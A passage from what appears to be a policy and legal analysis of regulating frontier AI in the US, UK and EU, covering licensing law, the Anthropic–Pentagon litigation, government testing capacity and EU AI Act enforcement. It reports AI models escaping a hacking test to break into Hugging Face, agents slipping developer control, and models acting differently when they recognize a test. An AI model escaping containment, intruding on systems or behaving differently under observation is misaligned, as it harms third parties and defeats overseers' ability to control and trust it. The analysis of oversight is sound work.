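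Courts would also ask whether the pass mark was arbitrary. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is the easiest danger to test for, because testers can check whether a software flaw exists and whether the model exploited it. A pass mark based on such tests should be easier to defend than one based on how much a model helps with biological weapons.

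Imposing penalties could take longer than a regulator would like. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not seek fines for fraud before its own judges, because the defendant had a right to a jury. It is unsettled how far this applies to a new safety regulator, but seeking large fines in court would be safer.

### A license to release

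American courts are most suspicious of speech rules that require permission in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the government may normally punish unlawful publication afterwards but not prevent it. The Court allowed narrow exceptions, such as for the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused to let the Nixon administration stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

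Some licensing of speech is lawful. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court allowed such boards only if the censor decides quickly, goes to court and proves its case there, and keeps any restraint before the judge's decision brief. Licensing standards must also be definite enough to stop officials from favoring speakers they like.

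If releasing a model were speech, Schiff's MONITOR bill would need all these protections because it requires approval for each release. Trahan's FRONTIER bill would be easier to defend because it lets the government act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk", a standard close to the exceptions in *Near*. The informal American practice of 2026 would be hard to defend under these rules if it became compulsory, because its framework is unpublished and it offers no route of appeal.

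The government's best reply is that a model is a product. The Food and Drug Administration approves drugs before sale, and this is not considered censorship, even though a drug company wants to tell patients about its product. The reply is most convincing for a model that acts on its own, for instance by breaking into computers, and weakest for one that only answers questions. How a company releases the model would also matter. Selling access through a website resembles providing a service, while publishing weights for anyone to download is closer to what Bernstein wanted to do. A license requirement for open models would therefore probably be harder to defend, even though officials cannot recall an open model once people have copied it.

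### A license to train

A limit on training stops a company from running a calculation but not from publishing anything that already exists. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. Under that decision, the government may regulate conduct that carries some expression if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts speech no more than necessary. A threshold of 10^26 operations applies whatever the model will talk about, so a judge would probably treat it like a limit on electricity use or a safety rule for laboratories.

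Developers would answer that training is how they make speech, and that the government cannot avoid the First Amendment by regulating training instead of the speech itself. They could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Court struck down a tax on large purchases of paper and ink because it fell on a few newspapers. An AI rule would also fall on a few companies. But the newspapers posed no special danger that could justify the tax, while a government could use the capabilities of the largest models to justify its rule.

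The reasons legislators gave for a training limit would affect whether it survived in court. If they said they feared models would spread false opinions, judges would treat the limit as a rule about content and apply the strictest test. A limit meant to prevent autonomous hacking or loss of control would be easier to defend. A common limit on research was also the more effective measure in Gan's model. Congress therefore has more constitutional freedom to regulate the stage of development that seems to matter most. But the President has less power over that stage than over releases, because no existing statute covers domestic training directly.

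### What the President can do without Congress

During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ordered him to give them back in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. An order to stop training AI models would need a statute for the same reason. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) makes the same point about mandatory licensing, and predicts that courts would immediately block a permit system that lacked a plausible legal basis.

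A vague statute may not be enough, because under the major questions doctrine an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing electricity companies away from coal. In a 2021 case closer to the present subject, the Court ended a pause on evictions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had imposed during the pandemic. The agency had relied on a 1944 law on preventing the spread of disease, which mentions measures such as fumigation, and the justices doubted that this law could support a national moratorium.

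Three existing statutes look useful, but none covers much of what a regulator would want:

- **Export controls** can restrict foreign access to a model, as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did, but they do not give the government a general power over sales to Americans.
- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** lets the President block transactions that involve foreign interests after he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. It exempts "informational materials", and two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs, a defeat that the California Attorney General's Office recalls in *A Sobering Milestone* (2026).
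- **The Defense Production Act** lets the President put military orders first and collect information about industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report large training runs, and Trump cancelled that order in 2025. The act also lets the President allocate materials and facilities for national defense. A bold lawyer might argue that this covers computing power, but Congress wrote the act to increase production, and a court would want clearer words before letting the government use it to stop training.

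The tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, bears on AI because the government lost even though it had cited foreign threats. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented, has argued that the doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs.

Congress can solve the problem by writing clearly. SAFE would expressly let CAISSI limit the growth of capabilities, so judges would have little reason to doubt that Congress meant to grant that power. They would still ask whether Congress had given the agency some guiding principle, but almost every statute passes that test. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so if SAFE left "capabilities" vague, judges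 would decide what it meant.

### A general pause

Only Congress could order a national pause in frontier development. It would not have to explain its decision as an agency must, so it would avoid the objection that defeated the first drilling moratorium in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*. The pause would have to apply to a class of companies defined by what they do, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish a particular party without a trial.

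Companies would then demand compensation for lost profits and idle data centers. The closest precedent is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it planned how to protect the water, and landowners argued that any temporary ban on all use of their land was automatically a taking. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three and told courts to weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. It also suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

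A developer would have a weaker case than the landowners, because it could go on selling its existing models and could use or rent out its data centers for other work. Its expectations are harder to judge, because companies have spent enormous sums on data centers for training but have also told the public for years that AI is dangerous and needs regulation. A successful claim would normally bring compensation but leave the pause in force. The likely amount might still discourage Congress from imposing a long pause, and a company could use a good claim to bargain for a shorter one.

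### Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon

Anthropic's court fight with the Pentagon is about government purchasing, but it also bears on what any regulator may do. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

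Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. It won in California, where it sued over both men's orders, and lost in Washington.

| | District court, California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
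| Failure to follow required procedure | Serious | Harmless |
| Result | Permanent injunction | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts upheld, 2–1 |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government's only justification for its three actions against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. The Pentagon had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and had kept negotiating with Anthropic despite calling it a danger. The judge said national security was "not a blank check" for punishing critics. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the orders violated the separation of powers.

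The D.C. Circuit distinguished the California ruling without rejecting it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the different results mainly to the wording of the two statutes. The court also resolved ambiguity in the government's favor because of national security, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. It thought the government could reasonably worry that Claude might refuse a task during a military operation. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

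Both rulings stand for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

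Even the government's victory concerns its freedom as a customer, which is wider than its power to regulate private sales. An official who refused a license to a company that had criticized the administration would face the arguments that succeeded in California. The official's best protection would be to gather evidence before deciding and to give the company notice and a chance to reply.

### Foreign threats in court

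The strongest precedent for deference is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, accepting Congress's prediction that China could use data on 170 million Americans for spying and blackmail. The Court assumed that the law restricted speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the concern about data was unrelated to what people said on the app. Trump then put off enforcing the law for about a year while he arranged a sale.

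An American developer could easily distinguish that case, because no foreign government controls it. Officials would have to argue that foreigners might steal or misuse its models, which is a plausible but less direct threat. Courts have also ruled against presidents during wars, as in the steel seizure and Pentagon Papers cases. Still, the rivalry clearly helps the government. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's ban, it weighed Anthropic's financial losses against having judges manage military supplies during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

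If rivalry with China eased, the President would lose more legal power over AI companies than Congress would. Emergency powers depend on a foreign threat, and export controls on models would be harder to justify. Congress would keep its power over commerce, which has never depended on a foreign enemy. Courts would defer to Congress slightly less when it restricted speech, but it could make up for much of that with hearings and evidence. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), which involved no foreign threat, the Supreme Court accepted Congress's predictions about the cable television market because a long record supported them. Legislators would also find it harder to oppose a law by citing China, so Congress would face less political resistance to regulation.

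States might also gain room to regulate if the rivalry subsided. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements the President had made with European governments. An administration that presented AI as a contest with China could try a similar argument against California's SB 53, although a general wish to win is much less specific than a signed agreement. The argument would have little support once the contest faded. But if the rivalry ended through a formal agreement with China on AI, SB 53 could be at risk wherever it conflicted with that agreement.

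## Whether governments can test what they would license

Even if courts accepted a licensing law for AI models, officials would have to decide which models deserve a license. To do that, an agency must know which models exist, including those that companies use only internally. It must get access to each one early enough to act on the test results, measure its dangerous abilities and judge how much danger is too much. It must then detect violations, or fines will deter little. Government testers have become fairly good at measuring dangerous abilities but are weaker at the other tasks, mostly for reasons unrelated to China.

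### Three official testers

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the testing unit in the US Commerce Department. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, does similar work with far more money. The European Commission's AI Office, founded in 2024, enforces the EU's AI Act and is still learning to test models itself.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
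|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | $10 million a year | About £66 million a year | €46.5 million at its start |
| Staff | Very small, with recent departures | Over 100 technical staff | Over 125, most of them not testers |
| Legal right to examine a model | None | None | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Access in practice | Companies volunteer | Companies volunteer | Can demand it |
| Published work | No model reports since June 2026 | Regular evaluations | Mainly guidance for companies |

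The British figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, a newspaper column, and it fits the estimate in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that CAISSI has about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government promised its institute another £120 million in October. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so CAISSI's yearly budget is less than a tenth of the cost of training one such model.

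The China argument does not explain why CAISI has so little money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a House hearing in July at which Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, agreed that the unit needed more funding. He said that people able to test models can easily earn more in the private sector, and that he hoped to attract them for short "tours of duty". Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the unit in law would provide $20 million a year. He thinks it needs about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide that much because nobody could yet say what the right amount was. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, would have voted for the amendment.

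The AI Office, by contrast, has the strongest powers of these bodies but probably the least experience of testing. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer. In 2025, however, it was looking for contractors to help with evaluations, at a cost of about €9 million.

### CAISSI in 2026

CAISSI had three heads in 2026. In April a former Anthropic researcher became director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of CAISSI's parent institute, took over as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. CAISSI still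 had no permanent head in November.

In June, days after Trump signed the order that put the National Security Agency in charge of classified hacking tests, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials reportedly told the unit to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order. Some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that the unit was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to keep the unit strong, which could be a sign of regulatory capture, but the company may also prefer testers it knows to unfamiliar intelligence officials.

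The halt began in the same month as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic about Claude Fable 5, and the unit published no assessment of that model. In October CNA relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move would fix coordination problems with Commerce. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think being closer to the President could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry.

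The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA's role too. The agency's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

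Rivalry with foreign powers explains some of the secrecy, so better relations with China would weaken the case for it. But detailed hacking tests could also help criminals, so officials would still keep some of them secret. The flat budget, the turf war and the feud with Anthropic would also remain.

Britain's institute also depends on the White House, because most frontier developers are American. The administration had asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release. Although the request had no legal force and came from an ally, it threatened to cut off the world's best-funded testers. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported on October 11, citing the Telegraph, that the administration had dropped the request. The next day Britain's AI minister said the institute was evaluating the latest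 models after work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

### One evaluation, from access to publication

Voluntary access allowed the British institute to test Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and offered it only to selected organizations. The institute published its findings six days later, so it had probably started testing before the announcement.

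The institute gave Mythos Preview a set of self-contained hacking problems. It solved 73% of the hardest problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human professional. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it, and the next best averaged 16 steps.

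The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company, because its simulated network had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The model also failed a simulated attack on an industrial plant, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the testers learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. About a month later they reported that a newer version had finished that simulation too, so a license based on the April result would soon have been out of date.

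Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model that succeeds one time in four would fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time, so a regulator that approved any model with no successes in ten would occasionally approve it. More attempts would narrow the range but take more time and computing power.

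A regulator would then have to decide what score is too high, which the institute did not try to do. That depends on who gets the model, how good its safeguards are and how well potential victims can defend themselves. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government and Anthropic agreed that a jailbreak existed but disagreed about whether it mattered.

Other dangers are harder to measure than hacking. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in an AP story that América TeVé carried in Spanish, points out that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. If testers check only that an agent booked the right flight, they can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds the problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes a test and may behave differently as a result. Apollo,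 which tests models for deceptive behavior, wants evaluators to have access to more than the finished model. It would gain business from that, but the technical point is sound.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. No public account credits a government agency with detecting the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
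|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees that models under test have reached the open internet |
| July 9–13 | The models attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it has also reported to law enforcement |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| July 23 | A White House official says Kratsios has received a briefing |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside researchers publish reports |
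| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intruder. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it did not know which model was behind the attack. Its staff first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A government investigator who relied on the same commercial products might have been blocked too.

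OpenAI (2026) says that its security team also noticed the activity. But according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that its models had hit Hugging Face only when it asked the company to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). Those signals went back to May, six weeks before the attack. California's SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report them, since nobody had suffered the kind of harm the law covers.

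Officials seem to have learned most of what they knew from the two companies. A White House official said that Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (CNA, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). The FBI declined to comment (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). The OECD's public register of AI incidents had an entry by July 20, which did not name OpenAI (*Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*).

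The investigators worked mostly at OpenAI's invitation. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike and let in three people from nonprofits, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. These three were at first given two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered far worse than a human researcher's.

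California seems to have learned more. In its complaint, the state claims that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state also claims that when another agent escaped on September 20, OpenAI noticed within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours. No court has tested these claims, and not every incident was necessarily a successful attack. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. If the numbers are right, though, officials who could sue learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did.

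Britain's autumn budget includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit would give the state its own investigators, but it would still need companies to report incidents that have no outside victim, as was the case in May.

### Inspectors inside the companies

A review before release would have missed the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to sell the research prototype that carried out most of it. Embedded inspectors would watch training and internal use as they happen, and companies began a voluntary version of this in the autumn.

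In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating the company. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard, because in December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients.

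OpenAI signed up four assessors on November 16, and their terms differ:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff they can interview.
- **METR** is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October.
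- **Transluce** is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, using models and documents that OpenAI has approved.
- **Goodfire** is analyzing models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, argues that none of this amounts to an independent investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four evaluators good choices and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to embed them, but he agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Apollo did win the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, as it reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This matters a lot because readers can then discount a reassuring result accordingly.

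A law could make access compulsory, as the SAFE bill would by placing government evaluators inside companies. The government would then have to find evaluators who can follow the work of some of the best-paid engineers in the world. A six-person team for each of five developers would need only 30 people, but they would often come from the developers and might hope to work later for the company they evaluate. Hiring from developers can cause political trouble even when nobody has done anything improper, as the case of the director who lasted a few days in April shows.

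### Licensed auditors and reports of computing power

Trahan's FRONTIER bill would avoid some of the hiring problem by licensing private organizations to assess the largest developers, since they can pay market salaries and add staff faster than an agency can. The weakness, as in accounting, is that the company under examination chooses and pays the examiner. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board that inspects the auditors of public companies and can bar them, and it stopped audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients. An AI law would need similar provisions. The government would need fewer experts than if it did the assessments itself, but it would still need officials who know enough to recognize a bad audit.

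The field of outside assessors is also very small. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI and was involved in the Hugging Face investigation. In the AP story, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what purpose government testing serves if companies build their own evaluation systems and hire outsiders. One good answer is that someone has to check the work of assessors who need the companies' permission to come back.

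Reports of computing power would help with a different gap, knowing which models exist. Training a frontier model takes a large data center for months, so developers and cloud companies could report runs above a threshold, as President Biden's order required until Trump cancelled it. Officials might have learned of OpenAI's research prototype from such a report, but they would not have learned what it could do. A developer can also make a model considerably more capable with further training that uses much less computing power than the original run.

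Governments depend on companies for testing tools too. According to *Budget Bytes*, from the British trade association techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and access to the UK's new biosecurity program. This support is useful and probably cheaper than any alternative, but the program's staff may hesitate to criticize companies whose donations they rely on.

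### How other regulators built their expertise

The American government built the first nuclear reactors, so the Atomic Energy Commission started out employing many of the people who understood them, an advantage that AI regulators lack. The commission also promoted nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress split it up so that the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would only regulate. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed its own inspectors at every plant. It moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

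Aviation regulators could never hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so they have long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification on the government's behalf. This worked well for decades, until two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators found that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld information about the flight control software that caused the crashes. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over those employees. The United States has no AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates crashes without needing an airline's permission.

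The Food and Drug Administration is probably the closest model for an AI licensing agency. Drug companies run the trials using methods the agency accepts, and its reviewers check the data. This arrangement depends on an agreed way to show that a drug is safe, which took decades to develop, and AI testing has no equivalent yet.

The agency also pays for reviewers with fees that drug companies have owed since 1992, under a law that Congress renews every five years. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of reviewing human drugs, and reviews have become much faster. Critics say that the money makes the agency too eager to please the industry, and a similar fee for AI would attract the same complaint. But a fee of $20 million a year would be at most 0.4% of the revenue of any developer in the top tier of the FRONTIER bill. About five developers are large enough for that tier, so their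 fees would give CAISSI the $100 million that Obernolte thinks it needs. Because the law would require the fee, a developer that disliked a test result could not withhold the money, as it can now withhold access.

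## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let outside evaluators test their models. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have been legally required to evaluate them since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict the sale of their models. The Union imposed these rules although it depends on American and Chinese companies for most frontier models. It postponed other parts of the same law, partly because European governments and companies feared falling behind economically.

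### Duties that grow with computing power

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. One part regulates AI systems by their use and is strictest for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Another part regulates general-purpose AI models, whatever people use them for. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

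The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Free open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

The law adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could do large-scale harm to public safety, health or society. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of that provision, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. Its developer, even of an open model, must:

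- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack

The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so the rules cover more models, though the European Commission says it is reviewing the number. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose abilities match those of the leading ones, which partly answers Governor Newsom's objection that size thresholds miss small but dangerous models.

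The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Officials in Brussels should therefore hear about a large model before its training ends, whereas American officials lost that early notice when Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule.

The law is less clear about models that a company never sells. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". OpenAI could argue that this exempts the research prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission could answer that the law also requires developers to manage risks from development. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for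 technology, has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. No court has decided the question.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties in general terms. Independent experts filled in the details in a Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

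The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, a company writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and proceeds with a model only if the risk is within that limit. California's SB 53 contains no such condition. But each company largely sets its own limit, so a company willing to accept more risk can still comply with the Code.

The Code also defines incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. It gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model's escape, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's early signals in May 2026 might have counted as a reportable incident, depending on how serious they were and whether the law covered the prototype.

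The main developers responded differently:

- **OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral** signed the Code. Google did so while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe.
- **xAI** signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach.
- **Meta** refused in July 2025. It said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

xAI's choice is informative because safety duties are the ones that a racing company should dislike most. It objected to the rules on training data instead. Either it thought the safety chapter reasonable, or the chapter asked for little that it was not already prepared to do.

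### The first months of enforcement

The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). During that year, the AI Office treated companies that had signed the Code as acting in good faith even if they did not yet follow all of it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models start |
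| July 20, 2026 | Commission adopts procedures for testing models and enforcing the rules |
| August 2, 2026 | Commission can investigate, order changes and fine |
| August 24, 2026 | First formal information requests |
| November 6, 2026 | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for models released before August 2025 |

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk and can restrict a model's access to the European market, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's July procedures cover access to models through an API, which lets outside software use a model, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

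The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were not that simple. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. Recipients included companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

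The requests required some of the most advanced developers to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. This suggests that many companies ignored the rules while nobody could fine them, although some may have only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027.

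In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many AI incidents had occurred, which of them had affected Europe and what the companies had changed afterwards. Virkkunen said that the companies do report incidents but that Brussels lacked an overall view and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report cannot give regulators information that the companies themselves lack.

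Virkkunen also described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires only evaluation with up-to-date methods. The expectation that companies use outside evaluators comes from the Code, which allows exceptions. A company that had not signed the Code could therefore dispute that it had to use them.

Requests for information are the mildest of the Commission's powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter in which several research and advocacy groups ask the Commission to use its other powers, from official evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The groups also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, since the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. By the end of November, the Commission had not announced a fine or a ban on any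 frontier model.

### What the Omnibus delayed

The EU's amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before enforcement began. It changed some dates but not others.

| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
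| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change |
| Fines for developers of those models | August 2, 2026 | No change |
| Deadline for models released before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | No change |

The Omnibus therefore postponed the two high-risk deadlines by 16 and 12 months but did not postpone any duty on frontier models themselves. Frontier developers also got four more months to mark the output of existing products such as chatbots and image generators. A developer that sells a hiring tool benefits from the high-risk delay too, like any other seller of such a tool.

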